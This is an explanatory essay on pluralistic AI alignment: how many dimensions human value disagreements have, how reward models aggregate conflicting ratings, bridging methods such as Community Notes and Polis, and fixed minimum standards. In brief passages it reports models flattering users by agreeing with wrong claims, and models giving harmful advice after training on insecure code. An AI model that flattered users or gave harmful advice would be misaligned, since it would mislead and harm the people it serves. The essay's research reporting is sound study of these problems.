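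The researchers looked for common outlooks by replacing each rater's individual profile with the best match from a few shared ones. Two shared profiles kept 60 percent of the information about how people judged offensive chatbot conversations and 51 percent of that about American political opinions. Eight did about as well as individual profiles. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and for a collection of moral judgements built around some 4,000 values.

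The number of groups gives a clue to the number of dimensions, though the two aren't the same. If people are spread evenly along a line, splitting them into two equal groups captures 75 percent of the variation in their positions. The same split captures 37.5 percent if they are spread evenly over a square, and 25 percent in a cube. The figures of 60 and 51 percent lie between the line and the square, as one might expect with one strong axis and some weaker ones. The comparison is rough, because those figures measure usable information rather than variation, and real people may form clumps. Sorensen and colleagues warn that when grouping fails, they can't tell whether people differ in many ways or the method missed the right groups.

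### Answers that are too alike

People can choose only between the answers they see. If two answers are at the same place on an axis, a person's choice between them doesn't show where that person is on the axis.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common. They used Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. For everyday requests, they prepared one answer at each end of an axis and one in between. For example, a reply to someone who is grieving could offer religious or secular comfort. In a survey of 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, some people in every country leaned towards each end of both axes.

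The 21 language models tested were much more alike. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. When a model produced four answers for people to choose from, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional one. Even with the PRISM data, standard training methods struggled to learn preferences along the two axes. So if LoRe finds few dimensions in PRISM, that could be because the answers offered few real choices.

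When the researchers asked one model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose sharply to 60 percent. They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

The study shows convincingly that ordinary comparisons can miss well-known axes. The survey is weaker evidence that these two axes organise what individuals want from AI. Each participant saw 20 requests, of which only about seven concerned each axis. If everyone had chosen at random among the three prepared answers, participants' averages on each axis would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the differences between people may be due to chance.

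### One word, several meanings

Asking people to describe what they want avoids the problem of similar answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by the 1,500 PRISM participants. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 percent of the descriptions, while every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter.

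People meant different things by truthfulness, so it can add a dimension of disagreement even though nobody asked for an untruthful AI. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let users decide, while others wanted it to use reliable sources or follow expert consensus. Still others wanted it to state unpopular views that they thought it was suppressing. If someone asks whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, no single answer is likely to satisfy all of them.

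People disagreed openly on other questions. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not. Of those who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65 percent supported them and 23 percent opposed them. Many people also attached conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless a user asks for it, which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

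These percentages don't show how many dimensions there are either. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value may still care about it. Two people who independently classified a sample of the descriptions agreed only moderately. To count the dimensions, one would also need to know whether people who reject a human-like AI tend to take the same side on restrictions.

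### How a better count might work

Several features of the existing data make real axes of disagreement easy to miss. Strict rules for raters and answers that are too alike both suppress disagreement. Twenty raters can't reveal an outlook held by one person in a hundred unless one of them happens to hold it. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak axes are hard to detect even in a larger group when each person makes about four choices.

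A more convincing study would ask many people to judge answers to a wide range of requests, where the answers differ in the values they express. It would fit models with one, two, three and more functions, and report how well each predicted new people's choices on new topics. The Community Alignment data are a good starting point because they contain many conversations per person and record who made each choice. So far, the evidence supports the claim that a single score misses predictable differences between people, but doesn't establish how many dimensions those differences have.

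### Whether values must be simple to be learnable

Some people who write about AI alignment argue that the number has to be small, because otherwise no AI could learn human values from behaviour. They rely on a formula that the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, for a program that learns what someone values by watching them act. The number of demonstrations is

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

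Here k is the number of features that the person's values depend on, ε is how far the program may fall short of the person's own performance, γ is how much the future counts, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations. Ten features require about 120 million, almost 180 times fewer.

The calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but a program with fewer might also succeed. Their k is also the number of considerations within one person's values, not the number of axes on which people differ. If everyone weighed a thousand considerations the same way, a program could learn their shared values from everyone's combined behaviour.

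Modern AI systems also build on earlier training. LoRe, for example, starts from a reward model that has already learned to judge answers, which is why a handful of choices from a new person can be useful. Freedman cites a related study in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. A weaker version of the argument is therefore sound: the fewer axes people differ on, the fewer questions it takes to find out where a new person stands.

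If about ten dimensions drive people's choices, predictions of those choices should improve quickly at first and then level off after about 150 comparisons per person. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added sample choices, but their main tests used at most 50 per new person, too few to show whether it levels off near 150.

When researchers trained language models to write insecure code, the models also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One or a few directions in a model's internal numbers seem to control much of this behaviour, which might suggest that morality, as the model has learned it from human writing, has very few dimensions.

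But a single direction of this kind can turn a model's sense of right and wrong up or down only because the rest of the model already contains an understanding of good and bad. The direction doesn't show that this understanding has a short description. It also doesn't show that people agree, because a model that has learned from everyone's writing could have one direction for goodness even if people disagree about which acts are good.

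## What the number of dimensions implies for the values an AI is given

Suppose people's disagreements about an AI assistant came down to a single axis, namely how freely it should give its own opinion on moral questions. At −1 it never does so, and at +1 it does so whenever someone asks. If 60 percent of people want −1 and 40 percent want +1, there is one dimension and majority rule has a clear winner. But the developers still have to choose an alignment target, meaning the values or objective they train the AI to follow, and there are at least three candidates:

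| Target | Position | Average distance | Average squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
| Mean | −0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Each target does best on one of the three measures. To choose a target, the developers have to decide how much worse it is to leave a few people very dissatisfied than to leave many slightly dissatisfied, and they can't work that out from people's positions on the axis. They could also give each camp its own assistant, which would reduce every distance to zero.

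### One reward model for everyone

The usual method trains a single reward model on all raters' comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, this approach assumes that raters' disagreements are noise around a shared standard. The method has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

When raters really do disagree, the method becomes a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer would win against a randomly chosen rival. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score r. At the best fit, no change to a single score can improve the predictions, which requires for every answer y that

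Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

Both sums run over all answers z, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The function σ turns a lead in score into a predicted chance of winning, and P is the actual share of people who prefer y to z. The left side rises with y's score, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

This holds for any number of dimensions. But a Borda score depends on which rivals an answer faces, and that can change the result even on a single axis. In the opening example, let answer A be at −1 and answer B at +1. A wins 60 percent of their comparisons. Now add answer C at +1.1, which everybody likes slightly less than B:

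| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although most people still prefer A to both alternatives. The majority could bring A back to the top by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and his co-authors point out that raters may have such an incentive to misreport.

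Near-copies like C are common in practice because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close. Developers also often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which changes the voting rule. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first again.

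Borda scores also don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the poorest 20 percent of users, while the other 80 percent lose 1 unit by reading it. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by 1.2 units on average but lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the trained chatbot would leave it out.

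The same researchers tested pooling on real comparisons between answers, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4 percent of cases, while one trained on both halves did so in 25 percent. The researchers then had a model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the figure to 13 percent, and the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. They didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the effect on an actual assistant could differ.

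### How a unanimous preference can lose

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it has to work from features that answers share. This can make its rankings conflict with the raters' preferences. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the usual training method can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. It can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences that different weights would have matched.

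Here is an example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two thirds of raters care only about detail and one third only about warmth. They compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | −0.004 |
| R | 100 | −200 | 0.50 |
| S | 300 | −400 | 0.88 |

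Everybody prefers Q to P because Q has slightly more detail and warmth. But the best-fitting weights are about −0.0011 for detail and −0.0030 for warmth, so the model scores Q below P, even though nobody dislikes either quality. Raters are split two to one on the other five pairs, and the model can match those votes well only with negative weights. Ranking P and Q wrongly barely worsens the fit because they differ so little.

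This failure comes from having too few features to fit all the comparisons. It can happen even when people disagree along only one dimension, since the two groups of raters could be placed on a single axis.

A reward with one feature is even more limited. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that if three answers lie at 0, 1 and 2 on one feature, a weighted reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, one for each direction, and neither puts the middle answer first. In the opening example, such a reward could rank −1 or +1 first but not the compromise at −0.2, even if everyone came to prefer it.

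More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimous preferences can still lose when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Better data can help. Under suitable conditions, weighted rewards respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and cover every direction equally, though these rewards may still contradict majorities.

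Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. The candidates for each place are the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and the rule picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. Nasipuri and colleagues allow small corrections to individual scores while fitting the weights. On a real preference dataset, their weights violated unanimous and majority preferences 16 percent less often than weights from the usual method.

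All these failures are worst cases. Developers also often adjust the features during training, which the proofs about weighted sums don't allow for, and large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace voters. An answer that is better by every principle could then score lower.

### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

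Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far people's average satisfaction can fall because developers see only comparisons. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(β·(value of y − value of z)). The constant β measures how reliably choices follow values. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99 percent of the time. Distortion is the highest possible average value divided by the average value people actually get. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

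(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

Pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the answer with the highest average value even when there are only two kinds of people. Suppose 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer wins 99 percent of its comparisons in the first group and 38 percent in the second, so it wins about 50 percent overall. Every other pair is also evenly split, so the comparisons don't show which answer is special. Its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other. If there are many answers, a method that relies on these comparisons can only choose at random, and will get about two fifths of the possible value.

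For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard reward-model training is at least about β, which is twice this limit. Developers also usually keep the trained AI close to the original model. Under that restriction, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unlimited for some choices of which pairs to compare.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. When three options form a majority cycle with equal margins, it picks each a third of the time, so it can still reach a decision despite the cycles that McKelvey found in two or more dimensions. In the opening example, however, it always picks −1 and gives the minority nothing.

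None of these limits involves the number of dimensions. More information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, unlike one, can reveal the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a simple enough structure. Developers could then pursue other goals, such as avoiding answers that please half the public and upset the rest.

### Approval across a divide

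Bridging methods look for options that people on both sides of a divide approve of. They depend much more directly on the number of axes, since someone has to identify the divide first. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. The basic formula, published in 2022, predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u measures how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on one axis, which the program finds from the ratings. i_n measures the approval the note gets regardless of where users are on the axis. Under the original rule, a note needed an i_n of about 0.4 to count as helpful. X has since added other models alongside this one.

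Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and the two sides are at −1 and +1. One side rates a note 0.9 on average and the other rates it 0.1. The formula fits this with i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.4 in the direction of the note's supporters, so the note fails, even if 90 percent of users are on the side that likes it and its average rating is therefore 0.82. A note that both sides rate at 0.8 has an i_n of 0.5 and passes, despite its lower average.

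Now suppose users also disagree about something unrelated to the fitted axis, such as how much to trust official sources. The 90 percent who trust them rate a third note 0.9, the rest rate it 0.1, and both sides of the axis have this same 90/10 split. Each side's average rating is then 0.82, so the program sets i_n to 0.52 and passes the note as one that both sides agree on. A model with a second axis would have set i_n to 0.2. A minority of the same size can therefore block a note only if it disagrees along the fitted axis.

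The number of dimensions matters in practice. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second axis clearly improved predictions of Community Notes ratings. Adding it would protect more minorities but leave fewer notes that satisfy everyone.

Polis, a website for large online consultations, has a similar problem. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software uses the votes to map the participants, usually in two dimensions, and divides them into groups. It then looks for statements with support in every group, for instance by multiplying the groups' levels of support. With two groups of equal size, a statement with 90 percent support in one and 30 percent in the other scores 0.27, while a statement with 60 percent support in both scores 0.36. Both have 60 percent support overall, but dissent lowers the score less when it is spread evenly across the groups.

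In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI should follow. They then trained a language model on the principles that had support across the groups. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed that the public can write principles that developers can use. But selecting for agreement leaves out the subjects that divide people most. Community Notes can leave a post without a note when none has support across the divide, but an AI has to respond somehow when a user asks about assisted dying, and some people will dislike even a refusal.

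### Different models for different people

If no single answer satisfies everyone, developers can give people different ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two answers and two equally common kinds of user. Each kind prefers a different answer, which it values at 1, and values the other at 0. Using the same random mix of answers for everyone gives an average value of 0.5, but giving each kind its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

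Their method starts from a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns what to show people from one comparison per person. It aims to ensure that no group would much prefer some other fixed mixture. They tested it with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. They measured how far the worst-served group fell short of the best single mixture for that group:

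| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Choosing coffees at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Learning the population's overall preferences served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random. The researchers selected the groups after looking at some of the data, partly because the groups' tastes differed, so arbitrary groups might benefit less. The groups also have to be known in advance, and people of the same age may have very different values.

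Personal models like LoRe and PAL don't need groups because they estimate each user's position, which is easier when there are few dimensions.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else, whereas an assistant's answers often affect people other than the user. If someone asks for help writing an anonymous accusation against a neighbour, a model fitted to that user's values leaves out the neighbour's interests. Society still needs a common decision about which requests an AI should refuse and how it should treat third parties. Developers also need a default for users they know nothing about. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personal models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalisation. People disagree about where to set those limits too,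 and they have to decide that together.

### Negotiated standards and a fixed floor

All the proposals so far start from people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. People who disagree about religion or taxes might still agree on how an assistant should behave, much as patients with opposing politics can agree on how a doctor should behave. This approach doesn't require mapping everyone's values. But negotiators with several issues to trade can face the same cycles and agenda power as a legislature, and someone has to decide who takes part.

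Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a negotiation among people with harmful values could result in those values being endorsed. They propose a fixed minimum standard that does not depend on people's preferences. An AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it tracks reality well enough to solve the user's problem, and it must do this accurately, honestly and lawfully. Beyond that minimum, it can adapt to local conventions and to the many legitimate ways of weighing values against each other.

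Their main argument is that people say they want accurate and honest AI systems but often reward flattery when they judge actual answers. Training on those judgments has produced models that agree with users who are wrong. On this view, adding dimensions or choosing them better wouldn't help, because the judgments are a poor guide to what people want on reflection.

A floor excludes every option beyond a set boundary. If it ruled out everything below −0.5 in the opening example, the majority's best permitted outcome would be −0.5, and the mean of −0.2 would be unaffected. A floor can also protect values that everybody shares, which don't show up in a count of dimensions, and values that people refuse to trade for anything else.

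The argument is strongest for factual accuracy, since developers can test forecasts and factual claims against events without asking what people would like to be true. Lawfulness is harder to separate from politics, because laws come from combining people's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that they mean predictable and equal application of rules, and don't claim that every law is just. They also accept that honesty can't be absolute in practice. In their view, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, and how strictly developers enforce even this floor is a compromise with what users will tolerate.

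### Raters, scales and disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such decisions change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They rated every answer on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases.

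The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of these data and had another AI model score the results. In one comparison, they changed only how they combined the toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
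| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The rating scale mattered less. The reduction was 0.242 with five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The choice of raters mattered even less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and on Black participants' ratings was similar.

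Keeping every rating may help partly because it provides more data. Keeping only unanimous answers discards most of the ratings, and the two-option scale left out neutral ones. But averaging worked much better than the majority rule, even though both give only one rating per answer, which suggests that minority ratings contain useful information.

The experiment is good evidence that seemingly technical choices affect how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that keeping disagreement represents people better, because the researchers measured success by lower toxicity, and people disagreed about what was toxic. Men, for example, rated the same answers as less toxic than women did. People within each demographic group also disagreed considerably, so a model for women or for conservatives would still have to combine conflicting values.

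### Who chooses the questions

Participants in this experiment could rate an answer's toxicity or helpfulness but not its truthfulness, which was the most common request in the PRISM survey. The researchers also chose prompts about gender, so the ratings could show little about how people differ on religion or the economy.

The mix of questions also affects what a trained model gets right. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that kinds of comparison that are more common, or that involve larger differences, can influence the fitted reward more. If only 10 of a developer's 1,000 comparisons concern assisted dying, a model that gets all ten wrong can still be right 99 percent of the time. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training methods often apply a particular voting rule even when their designers meant to stay neutral. Developers who choose questions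 for convenience can likewise give some kinds of comparison more influence without intending to.

Letting the public write the questions, as Polis does, takes some of this power away from developers. But it favours people with the time to take part, and moderators can still remove statements. Developers could also publish their prompts and let outside groups add others, especially on subjects that divide people within the usual camps. They would then have to decide how many questions each subject deserves, and counting dimensions can't settle that because the count depends on the questions already chosen.
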